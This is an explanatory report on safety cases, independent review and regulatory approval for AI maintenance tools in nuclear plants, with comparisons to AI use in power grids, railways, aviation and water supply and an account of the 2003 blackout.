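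The four aims need very different evidence. If the detector misses a fault while it only adds warnings to the existing alarms, the plant is about as safe as it was without the detector. If the plant is running closer to a limit because it has the detector, the same miss could leave too little margin. A single safety case for all four aims would need evidence strong enough for the last one, and a plant that bought the detector for early warnings might not have that evidence.

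According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the group concluded that an explainable AI system still needs defence in depth where the safety stakes are high. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that, for such uses, participants suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second opinion on conventional methods. They also wanted independent checks of the data, records that let an auditor trace it, and tight boundaries that stop the software from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

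The industry still lacks agreed standards for testing AI, practical limits on where to use it, and common labels for data from different plants. Few people understand both AI and nuclear operations. If regulators could see live plant data, they might share legal responsibility for faults they could have noticed but missed.

The report recommends working groups to write guidance on these gaps, on training, and on managing the risks that remain after testing. Nuclear News adds that the industry's long study of human decisions could help it set expectations for AI decisions. The agreement among seven countries can help a vendor anticipate what regulators will ask for, but it doesn't show that such a detector works, because the exercise used a hypothetical one. The conclusions on defence in depth are also close to what three of the regulators had already written.

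### What an independent reviewer has to check

An independent reviewer should report to someone outside the project, be free to recommend rejection, and receive the same pay whatever she recommends. She or her team needs to understand both the plant and the software. She should also start early. Bloomfield and Rushby consider outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that such reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changing the design is expensive.

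Her review should begin with the top claim. The limit of three misranked reports comes from a single year. A committee that averaged one misranked report a year would misrank three or more in about 8% of years, so the limit may be too generous. A limit based on several years of old reports would be fairer.

She should then work from the original records. For the screener, this means classifying a sample of the test reports without seeing anyone else's labels, and reading the six serious reports that the tool ranked as minor. If all six describe boric acid deposits, the tool has a weakness in recognizing corrosion that the average miss rate of 2% doesn't show. She also needs to watch the staff at work and compare the settings in use with those in the test. If the team has marked a doubt as resolved, she should find out who resolved it and on what grounds.

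The supplier's own tests can't replace this work. They address at most the first of the four supporting claims, because the supplier doesn't know how often this plant's staff object or where a failed report goes. Even for the first claim, the supplier may have used other plants' reports and its own definition of "serious". It also earns money if the plant adopts the model, and it can choose which results to publish. Its tests are still useful because it knows the model best and may have far more data than one plant. The reviewer can rerun some of them and add cases that the supplier had no reason to try.

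Safety cases are long, which makes language models appealing as reviewers. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed the safety case for a pump that delivers drugs to patients. Two claims in the document had the same label, G3, and the model flagged both as unsupported when only one was. The duplicate label was a real flaw that might have confused a person too. This one example doesn't measure how often such models make mistakes, but it shows that a human reviewer has to check their objections as well as their approvals.

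### AI that writes the safety documents

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had produced a 208-page licence document in one day. The department said this job normally takes a team four to six weeks. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the form that the NRC requires for a commercial plant. It also listed missing information. The department hopes such tools will speed up the deployment of new reactors.

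The document was one chapter of an application. The American Nuclear Society reported that an expert reviewer called it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. The single day covers generating the text, but not the expert's review or the time other experts spent writing the tool's detailed instructions. The four to six weeks is the department's estimate of the usual time, not a measurement of a team doing the same job. The saving may well be large, but nobody has published a measurement of it from start to finish.

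In a separate test, reported in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a Microsoft tool draft a chapter about a hypothetical small gas-cooled reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The draft gave the containment's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second, but the design document's figure was 5,500. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility was designed for no more than 20. The draft also contained leftover instructions and first-person remarks, but those are easier to notice than a wrong leak limit.

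The tool used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the team gave the same prompt for one section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both got the leak limit right. Claude's text got full marks on all four of the team's criteria, while GPT-5.2's left out the system that shuts the reactor down. Newer models therefore reduce the problem, though one section is too little to tell by how much. The safety analysts who reviewed the full GPT-4o chapter estimated, without timing anyone, that starting from such a draft would save about half the writing time.

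Guerra and Khlaaf object to using AI to write safety cases at all. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, they argue that the main purpose of licensing is for the people responsible for a plant to understand its risks and show that they control them, not to produce a document. British nuclear principles likewise require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". An engineer who has to explain why a pump will start in an emergency may discover that she can't and fix the design, but she may never discover the problem if software writes the explanation for her.

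The usual reply is that experts review every draft. The Department of Energy describes a process in which experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, said experts always check the outputs, referring to the agency's use of AI in general.

Guerra and Khlaaf had anticipated this reply. They cite automation bias and argue that even experts struggle to find subtle errors in convincing text. A review careful enough to find them might take longer than writing the document by hand. They point to an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. They also cite a NASA literature review that found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise the writing of safety arguments.

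Some of this evidence is dated. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and some of the low accuracy scores that Guerra and Khlaaf cite come from quizzing language models on general facts without giving them documents to consult. But Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about understanding doesn't depend on the models making errors, because a plant could have a flawless document that nobody there had thought through.

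How serious this is depends on what the software writes. Gordian converted an analysis that experts had already written, so people had done most of the thinking, and much of the work the tool replaced was reformatting. In Idaho's test, the software drafted new text from design documents. The team, which included no nuclear safety specialists, presented this as an advantage, but it is what Guerra and Khlaaf fear. Neither side has measured whether reviewing a draft teaches an engineer as much as writing one.

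The concern grows if the regulator automates its side as well. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that AI agents for the applicant and the regulator exchange questions and answers directly, while people still make the decisions that matter for safety. They project that a 42-month review would take 15 months and cost 50 to 77% less. The agents would leave a complete record, which today's exchanges often lack. But the people making the final decisions would have taken part in far fewer of the discussions that led to them. In a later round, RegLab plans to examine the use of AI in writing safety cases (OECD NEA, 2025).

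Bloomfield proposes that each person with a part in the decision write a personal statement of what they understand about the system, so that a reviewer can check their understanding and others can challenge it. A second document would justify why that understanding is enough for the decision. The idea is at an early stage and has not been trialled.

A plant could try a simple version on the screener. Before the approver signs, a reviewer would ask her to explain, without the document, why claim 2 is the weakest and what would happen if staff stopped objecting. AI could still draft the description of the software and check that the numbers match throughout the case. The claims, the doubts and the reasons for accepting them are better written by the people who will have to answer for them, even though this saves less time.

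## What nuclear regulators require before deployment

A plant that has finished its safety case for an AI tool may still need a regulator's approval before using it. In the United States, whether it needs approval depends mainly on whether the tool changes the plant's licence documents, and only indirectly on how much harm a wrong output could do. A plant could therefore use a screener that closes condition reports without anyone reading them, and not need NRC approval. But it needs an amendment to its operating licence before it can replace scheduled calibration with a program that compares sensor readings.

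*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the US regulatory framework did not explicitly address AI. The requirements for a tool depend on its function and on the safety class of the equipment it affects. At the time, plants used AI only in applications that were not safety-related.

### Four US rules and four tools

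Version 1 of the hypothetical screener suggests a category, version 2 sets priorities that take effect unless someone objects, and version 3 also closes minor reports. The fourth tool monitors safety-related pressure sensors. Technicians used to calibrate all of these sensors at each refuelling outage. With the tool, they would calibrate only a few each time, plus any it flags.

**Quality assurance.** Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets 18 criteria for work that affects safety-related equipment, including design, purchasing and testing. One of them requires the plant to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. If an emergency pump keeps leaking after the report of the leak is closed, the licensee has broken this rule, whether version 3 or a person closed the report. The criterion doesn't explicitly require a person to read each report.

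The plant's own documents may require NRC approval. Each plant describes its quality assurance programme in a document that the NRC has accepted, and under 10 CFR 50.54(a) it needs advance approval for any change that reduces a commitment in that document. If the document commits the plant to having a committee review every condition report, version 3 would need approval and version 2 might. If it commits the plant only to screening reports, perhaps neither would. Two plants using the same screener could therefore face different requirements because their documents, written decades ago, are worded differently.

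**Changes without prior approval.** Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can make many changes on its own authority. It works through three questions:

1. Does the change require new technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits and test intervals? If so, the plant needs a licence amendment.
2. Does the change adversely affect the way equipment or procedures perform the functions in the plant's safety analysis report? If not, the plant can go ahead.
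3. If it does, would it meet any of eight criteria, such as a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions? A single yes means the plant needs an amendment.

The plant answers these questions itself, keeps a record and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The sensor tool needs an amendment under the first question because the technical specifications set the calibration interval. All three versions of the screener probably pass at the second question, because safety analysis reports describe how pumps and valves work, not how a committee sorts defect reports. A tool that reached the third question would be hard to judge, because the plant would have to decide whether an increase in likelihood was more than minimal without an agreed way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail.

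**Computers in safety systems.** Regulatory Guide 1.152 describes a method the NRC accepts for meeting its rules on computers in safety systems, such as the system that shuts down the reactor. A plant may propose another method because regulatory guides are not binding. None of the four tools is part of a safety system, but AI that decided when to start an emergency pump would be.

The cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires a plant to protect computers whose compromise could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, including supporting equipment. This probably covers the sensor tool, because an attacker who falsified its results could keep a faulty safety sensor in service. It is less clear whether the rule covers the screener. An attacker could do little with version 1 as long as the committee reads the reports, but could use version 3 to hide reports of a leak.

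| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Sensor tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appendix B** | The plant must still correct faults promptly | As version 1, and the plant checks its commitments | As version 2, with a conflict more likely | Applies to the tool's own design and use |
| **10 CFR 50.59** | Probably no approval | Probably no approval | Probably no approval | Licence amendment |
| **Guide 1.152** | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
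| **10 CFR 73.54** | Probably outside | Unclear | Arguably inside | Probably inside |

The entries for the screener are an interpretation of the rules, since the NRC does not appear to have published a decision on such a tool. The rules may also change because an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so a plant has to check the current text.

The joint paper by the three regulators would put version 3 in its highest region for consequence and autonomy, but no step in 50.59 triggers a review based on that rating. The plant has to decide for itself whether to treat the tool as seriously as the rating implies. There are reasons to leave the screener to the plant. The licensee is already responsible for safety, and the NRC would have little time for reactors if it had to approve every program that sorts text. NRC inspectors can also read the plant's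 condition reports and find badly ranked ones. However, they read only a sample, after the event, and may miss a serious report that the software has closed as minor because it looks like thousands of others.

### What the NRC asked for in 2000

The sensor tool has a precedent in online monitoring, which compares sensor readings while the plant runs. EPRI and several utilities formed a working group in 1994 to win NRC approval for the method. They sent the NRC a first version of their proposal in 1995 and a detailed one in 1998, and the NRC published its safety evaluation on 24 July 2000. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints the evaluation and explains how a plant could comply.

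In a conventional calibration, a technician checks an instrument's output against a series of known inputs across its whole range. The accuracy of those inputs is traceable to a national standard. Online monitoring software instead compares each reading with an estimate based on the other sensors, as an anomaly detector does. Under the proposal, a plant with four sensors for the same pressure would calibrate at least one at each outage, plus any that the software flagged. It would calibrate every sensor within four fuel cycles, and no sensor could go more than eight years without calibration. For one common reactor design, the minimum number of calibrations per cycle falls from 67 to 23, according to EPRI's tables.

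The NRC's staff required the new method to be at least as good as the old one, or else to have an insignificant effect on safety and advantages that outweighed its deficiencies. They found deficiencies. The software checks a sensor only at the plant's current operating pressure, not at the pressure where the sensor would have to trigger a shutdown. It compares the sensor's reading with an estimate that isn't traceable to a measurement standard. Technicians also see the instruments less often.

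EPRI conceded that online monitoring was not superior to calibration in every way, but argued that it was better overall because it could reveal a drifting sensor during the fuel cycle, while calibration reveals one only at the next outage. Its evidence came from about 6,700 past calibrations at 18 plants. Sensors had drifted up as often as down, and those measuring the same quantity did not tend to drift together. The staff accepted the argument, subject to 14 requirements.

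Several of these requirements concern how much sensor deviation a plant may tolerate. Suppose a plant sets its two limits at 1% and 2% of a sensor's range. If the sensor deviates by 0.5%, the plant does nothing. At 1.5%, technicians calibrate it at the next outage. At 2.5%, the plant must immediately declare it inoperable and do what the licence prescribes for a failed sensor. The NRC required a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that a sensor inside the first limit had drifted no further than the plant's safety calculations assumed.

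Most of the other conditions would translate to a screener, even though no rule requires it:

| NRC condition for sensor monitoring | Possible equivalent for the screener |
|---|---|
| Exclude instruments that normally read near the bottom or top of their range. A flow meter on an idle emergency pump reads zero whether it works or not. | Exclude reports too vague to judge, such as "gland dripping" with no equipment number. |
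| Calibrate at least one of each group of sensors by hand every cycle. | Have experts read a sample of closed reports every month, covering each type of equipment in turn. |
| Allow for the tool's own uncertainty when setting limits. | Use the upper limit of the miss rate, not the measured rate. |
| Keep the tool isolated from the safety equipment. | Give it read-only access where its task permits. |
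| Apply Appendix B to the tool's design and to the evaluation of its results, although the equipment is not safety-related. | Do the same, because people use the results to decide about safety-related equipment. |
| Run a full test with known inputs before first use and before each scheduled check, which EPRI set at every quarter. | Rerun a fixed set of old reports with known answers every quarter. |

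The Appendix B condition is the most relevant to AI in maintenance. NRC staff reasoned that the tool's results would determine how often technicians checked safety-related sensors, so the tool's quality had to match that of the sensors. The same reasoning applies to a screener that determines how soon someone looks at an emergency pump. But the screener has no licence amendment to which the NRC could attach the condition.

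EPRI and the NRC disagreed about where to specify the limit for declaring a sensor inoperable, an issue that matters for any tool with a threshold. The NRC wanted the limit in the technical specifications. EPRI advised in its guide that this should not be necessary and put the limit in a plant procedure. A plant can usually revise a procedure itself but needs the NRC's approval to change the technical specifications, so the choice determines who controls the threshold.

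### From a general approval to working plants

The NRC approved the idea of online monitoring without reviewing any algorithm, and left each plant to choose its own. EPRI's project preferred a technique that learns a plant's normal behaviour from past data, which today would count as machine learning. The NRC's requirements still make sense a quarter of a century later because they set conditions on how online monitoring is used, not on the mathematics. However, every applicant, and every reviewer of an application, had to work out afresh whether a particular algorithm met the requirements.

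The NRC commissioned a survey of on-line monitoring techniques, including neural networks, to help its reviewers. Hines and Seibert of the University of Tennessee completed the survey, *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, in 2005. It left several assumptions unresolved, including that the training data contained no errors and covered every condition in which the plant would later run. A plant that buys an anomaly detector today has to check this assumption about its training data.

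A later approval brought a simpler method to US plants. The engineering company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) proposed averaging the readings of sensors that measure the same quantity and flagging any that stray too far from the average. NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* found the method acceptable only for pressure, level and flow sensors. Each plant still needs a licence amendment and must address five plant-specific items. One is a "backstop", a maximum interval within which technicians must calibrate at least one sensor in each group. This guards against all the sensors in a group drifting together, which the software would not flag because the average would drift with them.

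Much of the evidence came from Sizewell B, a British plant that ran the software alongside manual calibration. The two methods agreed in 81.8% of cases. In 17.7%, the software flagged a sensor that technicians then found acceptable, and in about 0.5% it missed one that had drifted too far.

The 0.5% understates how often the software missed sensors that needed adjustment, because it is a share of all sensors, and most had nothing wrong with them. According to AMS's report, about 10% of sensors need adjustment after a fuel cycle. If that was true at Sizewell B, 100 in every 1,000 sensors needed adjustment, and the software missed five of them, or 5%. Hines and Seibert cite studies in which fewer than 5% of sensors needed adjustment, which would raise the miss rate to more than 10%. AMS considered the misses acceptable because technicians would have made more mistakes than that in ordinary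 calibrations. AMS's *RAI Responses* (2021) records that the NRC's staff pressed the company on the few cases of "non-conservative" drift, meaning drift in the unsafe direction.

The NRC approved the method in August 2021, more than twenty years after it had accepted the general idea. Southern Nuclear met NRC staff in September 2022 to discuss an amendment for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. AMS has since counted approved amendments for six reactors and requests for 11 more. The cost of an amendment and the quality assurance that the NRC required may each explain part of the delay, but nobody seems to have measured either. A vendor seeking approval for a diagnostic language model in a similar role may also face a long wait.

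### The gap assessment of 2024

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its existing rules could cope with AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Texas, carried out the assessment, which the NRC published in October 2024. It examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found potential gaps in 71 guides. For each guide it asked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide would help somebody evaluate it. Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories into which the gaps fell:

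| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person performs the task. |
| Special computations | Guides offer too little help in judging results that AI has calculated. |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes may leave out AI systems. |
| Habitability | Guides on control-room air and radiation assume that people work there, which may not hold for an autonomous plant. |
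| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work. This category contains the most guides. |
| Safety-related software | Guides suit AI about as well as other software but may need additions. |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals. |
| Training and human factors | Guides don't settle what operators must still learn, or when AI should hand control back to them. |

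Maintenance tools mostly fall under the first and fifth categories. The institute found few outright conflicts with the regulations, because most regulations specify what a plant must do but not whether a person must do it. The exceptions include rules that require physics-based models for calculating emergency core cooling and how easily metal fractures.

The NRC concluded that its framework was "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI. Matt Dennis, a data scientist who leads the agency's AI work, called the regulations "fairly flexible" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), but added that showing a model to be explainable would be harder. Flexibility also has a drawback, because a rule that doesn't require a person to read each condition report can accommodate version 3 of the screener without helping the plant decide whether that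 version is safe.

The institute recommended guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and the documentation of AI predictions. It could not identify existing standards that met this need. Professional bodies have written many standards on ethics, transparency and safety, but these are difficult to turn into practical tests. A plant can't yet satisfy the NRC by showing that its screener conforms to a recognised AI standard, as it might with a pressure vessel.

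### Neither new rules nor no change

An NRC working group then considered what kind of guidance to write. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented its conclusions in September 2025. The group had discussed nine options, and preferred five of them:

- a technical report in the NRC's NUREG series
- a research information letter, which passes research results to the NRC's licensing staff
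- interim staff guidance for reviewers
- a desk guide for staff
- one regulatory guide on AI for all uses

It considered four other options less desirable: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on standards from professional bodies, making new rules, and changing nothing. Dennis's reasons were the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology. A new rule takes years to write and would fix requirements for software that changes every few months. Without any guidance, applicants and reviewers cannot easily tell whether an application is complete.

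The preferred options are all forms of guidance, so none would legally bind a plant. The group also recommended that each branch of the NRC choose the form that suits its work, starting with near-term uses such as online monitoring and AI for cyber security. It pointed applicants to the 2000 evaluation and the review by Hines and Seibert as models for assessing current AI.

A desk guide for inspectors could be the most useful of the five for the screener. The plant probably doesn't need approval to use it, so an inspector may be the first person from the NRC to encounter it. The guide could include instructions to ask which reports nobody read and to examine some of those first.

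### What the NRC has issued since

Little of this guidance had appeared by early November 2026. The latest strategic plan listed on the NRC's AI page was the internal one from September 2025. Newer documents may be harder to find because US agencies began writing "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported from the agency's September 2026 workshop that a refreshed strategy was still months away. Most of the plans that officials described there also concerned the NRC's own staff, such as reducing inspectors' administrative work. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said that for plants using AI, the NRC needed to understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. This is a fair summary of a safety case, but an applicant would still not know how much evidence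 is enough.

The NRC is working with the French regulator ASNR and the German safety organisation GRS on a method for using and evaluating language software in nuclear oversight. The American part, which is similar to the screener, classifies and analyses the text of event reports, with experts keeping the final judgement. NRC staff who have seen such software misclassify their own reports will be better able to question a plant about its screener.

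The agency has gone further for new reactors. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, who develop control software, the agency anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors. These are very small units that an owner might want to run at a remote site with few staff. The older rules require licensed operators at the controls, so guidance alone could not permit autonomous operation. The proposed rule is not yet law, and it would not cover maintenance software at existing plants.

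### Britain, Canada and the IAEA

British law requires a nuclear licensee to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The licensee chooses how to do this and justifies its choices in a safety case. Every site licence contains the same 36 conditions, one of which requires the licensee to control any modification that may affect safety and to classify it by its safety significance. The regulator, ONR, can require the licensee to get its agreement before making the most significant changes.

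The British plant must therefore consider what could go wrong with version 3 even if no licence document mentions sorting reports. Another standard condition covers staffing changes that may affect safety, so the plant would also have to justify disbanding its screening committee. But the plant makes the first classification, and if it classes the screener as an office tool, it may get no more outside review than an American plant would. A goal-based system also makes it harder for a vendor to predict how much evidence will satisfy the regulator.

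Under the British system, Sizewell B obtained approval for online monitoring in 2003–4 and introduced it in small steps over three fuel cycles, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience*. British Energy, its owner at the time, hoped to extend the method to nearly 2,500 sensors (report in the NRC's archive). American plants had a general approval three years before Sizewell B got its approval, but the six reactors that AMS counts got their own almost two decades later. One plant is too few to show that the British system is faster, especially since Sizewell B had the general American approval to build on.

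Canada combines features of both systems. An operating licence there has a licensing basis, which includes the programme documents that the licensee submitted with its application. The licensee must notify the CNSC, the Canadian regulator, when it changes those documents, and needs the Commission's approval for anything outside the licensing basis. As in the United States, much depends on what the documents contain. But if they describe a screening committee, the regulator would probably learn about version 3 from the notice before an inspector came across it.

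The IAEA's 2025 publication on AI covers tools from design through quality monitoring in use. It also discusses human factors, explainability, how regulators can prepare, and graded approaches, in which the amount of evidence depends on the risk. A plant can use it as a checklist but not as proof of compliance. The IAEA describes the recommendations as experts' opinions, not a consensus of its member states, and the publication belongs to the lowest of four levels in its series. The agency's safety standards carry more weight, and national regulators decide how to apply them.

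### What a certificate could cover

None of the three national regulators offers a general certificate for AI tools. The closest equivalent is the NRC's approval of a method such as AMS's, which many plants can then cite. If regulators or industry bodies created a certificate, they would have to decide whether it applied to the model, the tool in a particular role, the supplier or the organisation that uses it.

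Certifying the model alone, as Levy and Perl's statistical certificate does, would save the most work because one set of tests could serve every plant. But the same language model can sort both complaints about office chairs and reports about emergency pumps, and the certificate would not cover the task or the people checking the work. Each update would also either void the certificate or leave it covering software that nobody had tested.

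A certificate for the tool in one role fits better with a safety case, which is just as specific. The NRC's approval of AMS's method is limited in this way. It covers only the kinds of sensor it lists, and other kinds need a separate evaluation. For the screener, the role might be "suggests a category to a committee that reads every report". Version 2 would then need its own certificate. Vendors would find this slow and expensive, particularly for improvements that make a tool safer. The certifier also can't know how each plant's workers write their reports, so each plant would still have to test the tool on its own files.

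Appendix B requires nuclear plants to check the quality of what they buy for safety-related use, and plants already audit the companies that make it. An audit of how a software company tests and releases updates would remain useful after the next update, unlike a test of the current model. But a careful company can still make a poor screener. Start-ups may also struggle with the paperwork, and the large developers whose language models they build on have little reason to agree to a nuclear audit.

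The last possibility is to certify the plant's own organisation. This would cover what happens inside the plant, such as when a committee stops reading or a planner gives an agent a new task. It also resembles the operating licence, which already makes the licensee responsible. The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy*, an outline from an industry group and not from ONR, proposes professional accreditation for people who work with AI in the sector and an assurance framework that combines technical skill with knowledge of the application. The outline also expects a new way of working with proportionally fewer people in safety management, which could leave a certified plant with too few of the people on whom its certification was based. Certification also wouldn't enable even a competent plant to find a flaw that its supplier conceals.

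The EU's AI Act splits the duties for high-risk uses between a system's provider and the organisation that deploys it. A similar split seems most sensible for nuclear maintenance. Plants would share a certificate for the tool in one role, and each would prove separately that its staff, data and settings meet the certificate's conditions. The NRC treats AMS's method this way, with one generic review and five items for each plant. Sharing a certificate would save plants from repeating the same tests, but any mistake in it would affect all of them, so each plant's own tests must be able to show that the certificate is wrong.

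## AI maintenance tools in power grids, railways, aviation and water supply

Grid operators, railways, airlines and water companies use AI to read maintenance reports, look for damage and watch sensors, much as nuclear plants do. Their regulators seldom approve the software itself, but some control how far a company may cut back human inspection because of it, or what happens when a company uses a tool for a new purpose.

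### Outage requests at California's grid operator

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. Companies that own power stations and lines ask it before they take equipment out of service for maintenance, which grid staff call an outage even if no customer loses power. CAISO handles hundreds of outages a day, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, and its staff check each request by hand because the details feed into studies of whether the grid can cope.

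In 2025 CAISO began a pilot of Genie, a language-model tool from Open Access Technology International. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes CAISO's plans for Genie to look for anomalies in new requests, find similar past outages and recommend next steps from CAISO's procedures. Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation, so its answers refer to particular requests and documents. An operator could ask which maintenance requests might limit power flow the next day on Path 66, a group of lines between California and Oregon.

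If Genie omits an outage request, the operator may approve two outages that are each safe alone but together leave too little capacity. CAISO's other software may still catch the conflict, since Genie supplements the existing studies.

OATI divided Genie into agents, each with a single job such as extracting keywords or comparing a request with old ones. It consulted more than 200 CAISO staff and built artificial test cases. By July 2025 grid operators were testing four agents one at a time, with plans to test them together later and have them in the outage software by December. These steps are sensible, but neither OATI nor CAISO seems to have published an error rate. Abhimanyu Thakur, an OATI vice-president, told Government Technology only that results so far were "very promising". CAISO planned to measure time saved first, but had not yet established how long a review took without Genie.

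CAISO says that Genie only advises and operators make the final decision. According to Latitude Media, Thakur described the same project as making California the first state to "actively manage" outages with AI, and expects the library to grow to hundreds of agents. There is no public evidence that Genie's role has grown. Any expansion will need only CAISO's own approval. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promise testing, review and executive approval for every AI tool, and CAISO also sets the criteria for the pilot's success. CAISO does have good reason to reject a tool that makes its own work harder.

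### Subway tracks, jet engines and sewers

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) and Google tested a tool called TrackInspect between September 2024 and January 2025. They mounted ordinary smartphones on A line subway cars to record sound and vibration, and software searched the recordings for patterns that suggested track defects. Human inspectors then checked the places it had flagged. The MTA reported that the software found 92% of the defect locations that its inspectors had found.

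The 92% is the share of the inspectors' own findings that the software also found, so it doesn't show whether the software caught defects they had overlooked or how often it raised false alarms. If inspectors find 1,000 defects in a year, software with this rate would miss 80 of them. That is tolerable while inspectors keep walking the track but would be serious if they stopped. They kept walking it during the trial, which the MTA could run on its own authority.

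US rules require people to inspect many main lines by eye twice a week. Freight railways also run cars with lasers and other sensors that measure the track's shape. Much of this equipment is conventional and does not use AI. In 2025 the railways' trade association asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let them cut visual inspections to twice a month where they used such equipment. In December 2025 the FRA allowed a cut to once a week, with deadlines for repairing the defects the equipment finds. The track workers' union objected that the equipment measures geometry and can miss things a person would notice, such as blocked drainage or a rotten sleeper.

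The FRA therefore decided how much human checking the technology could replace, without having to approve any algorithm. The NRC did much the same when it let plants calibrate fewer sensors. Both regulators could do this because rules already set how often people had to do the checks.

Airlines inspect the inside of a jet engine with a borescope, a thin camera fed in through a small port. GE Aerospace has developed an AI tool that selects images of the turbine blades, so that the technician judges a consistent set and doesn't have to search through a long recording. The company says this roughly halves the inspection time. It introduced the tool for the GEnx engine on large airliners and later extended it to the LEAP, which powers many smaller ones, for about the same task. As with weld inspection software, technicians could miss cracks that appear only in images the tool doesn't select.

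A technician still decides whether the blade is acceptable, and an authorised person has to sign before the engine returns to service. US rules require mechanics to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or others acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration. An airline therefore can't buy a different inspection program and skip the manual's steps unless the new method is acceptable to the agency.

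In England, Yorkshire Water worked with Siemens and the University of Sheffield on software that predicts sewer blockages. It compares the water level in a sewer with the level that recent rainfall should produce. If the water is higher than expected, a crew can clear the pipe before it overflows. The developers reported that in a pilot the software found nine in ten potential problems, up to two weeks ahead, with half as many false alarms as the earlier statistical method.

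These are the developers' figures, but they are easier to believe than most because sewers block often and a crew that opens the pipe can see whether the software was right. Yorkshire Water then planned to use the software more widely, and didn't need a regulator's approval to do so. English regulators set limits on pollution and can prosecute companies that exceed them, but they let companies choose their own monitoring software.

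### How a silent alarm contributed to the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, and some parts of the United States were without it for four days, according to the official report, *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004). No AI was involved, but one of the main causes was the failure of software whose only function was to inform people.

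The trouble began in northern Ohio, on the network of FirstEnergy, whose subsidiary ran the Davis-Besse plant. The plant was still shut because of the hole in its reactor head. FirstEnergy's control room had an alarm program to alert operators when equipment failed or a reading went out of range. The times below combine the investigations' findings.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stops working. Nobody receives a warning of this. |
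| 14:41 | The server that runs it fails, and a backup server takes over. |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too. |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and switches off. No alarm sounds. |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and switches off. |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same. |
| 15:42 | The lights in the control building flicker, and staff realise that something is wrong. |
| 16:06 | Another major line switches off under the extra load, and failures spread across the region within minutes. |

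Accounts differ on the time of the first malfunction. IT World Canada, reporting the investigators' interim findings, put it at 14:40, while NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) gives 14:14. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability rules for the grid. Its investigators had to work out the order of events from thousands of records because many recorders did not have synchronised clocks.

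FirstEnergy had no system for detecting that the alarms had failed. According to NERC, its computer support staff didn't know about the failure for 40 minutes, and they didn't tell the operators afterwards. The operators couldn't distinguish a failed alarm program from a period with no problems on the grid. They did have reasons to suspect a problem. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly switched off, but the control room had no alarm for it, and the operators continued to trust their screens.

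The wider collapse began an hour after the first line was lost. FirstEnergy's operators "took no action" during that hour that might have contained it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The US energy secretary called the blackout "largely preventable".

The Midwest grid operator, MISO, should also have noticed the problem. It used a program called a state estimator to calculate the condition of the whole regional network from measurements. An engineer had turned off the program's automatic trigger to check something by hand, then went to lunch and forgot to turn it back on. The two failures were unrelated, but together they left the region without either source of warning for much of the afternoon.

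FirstEnergy also had no equipment in the Cleveland–Akron area to disconnect some customers automatically when the voltage dropped. NERC concluded that such equipment, which doesn't depend on operators knowing what is happening, would very probably have confined the blackout to that area.

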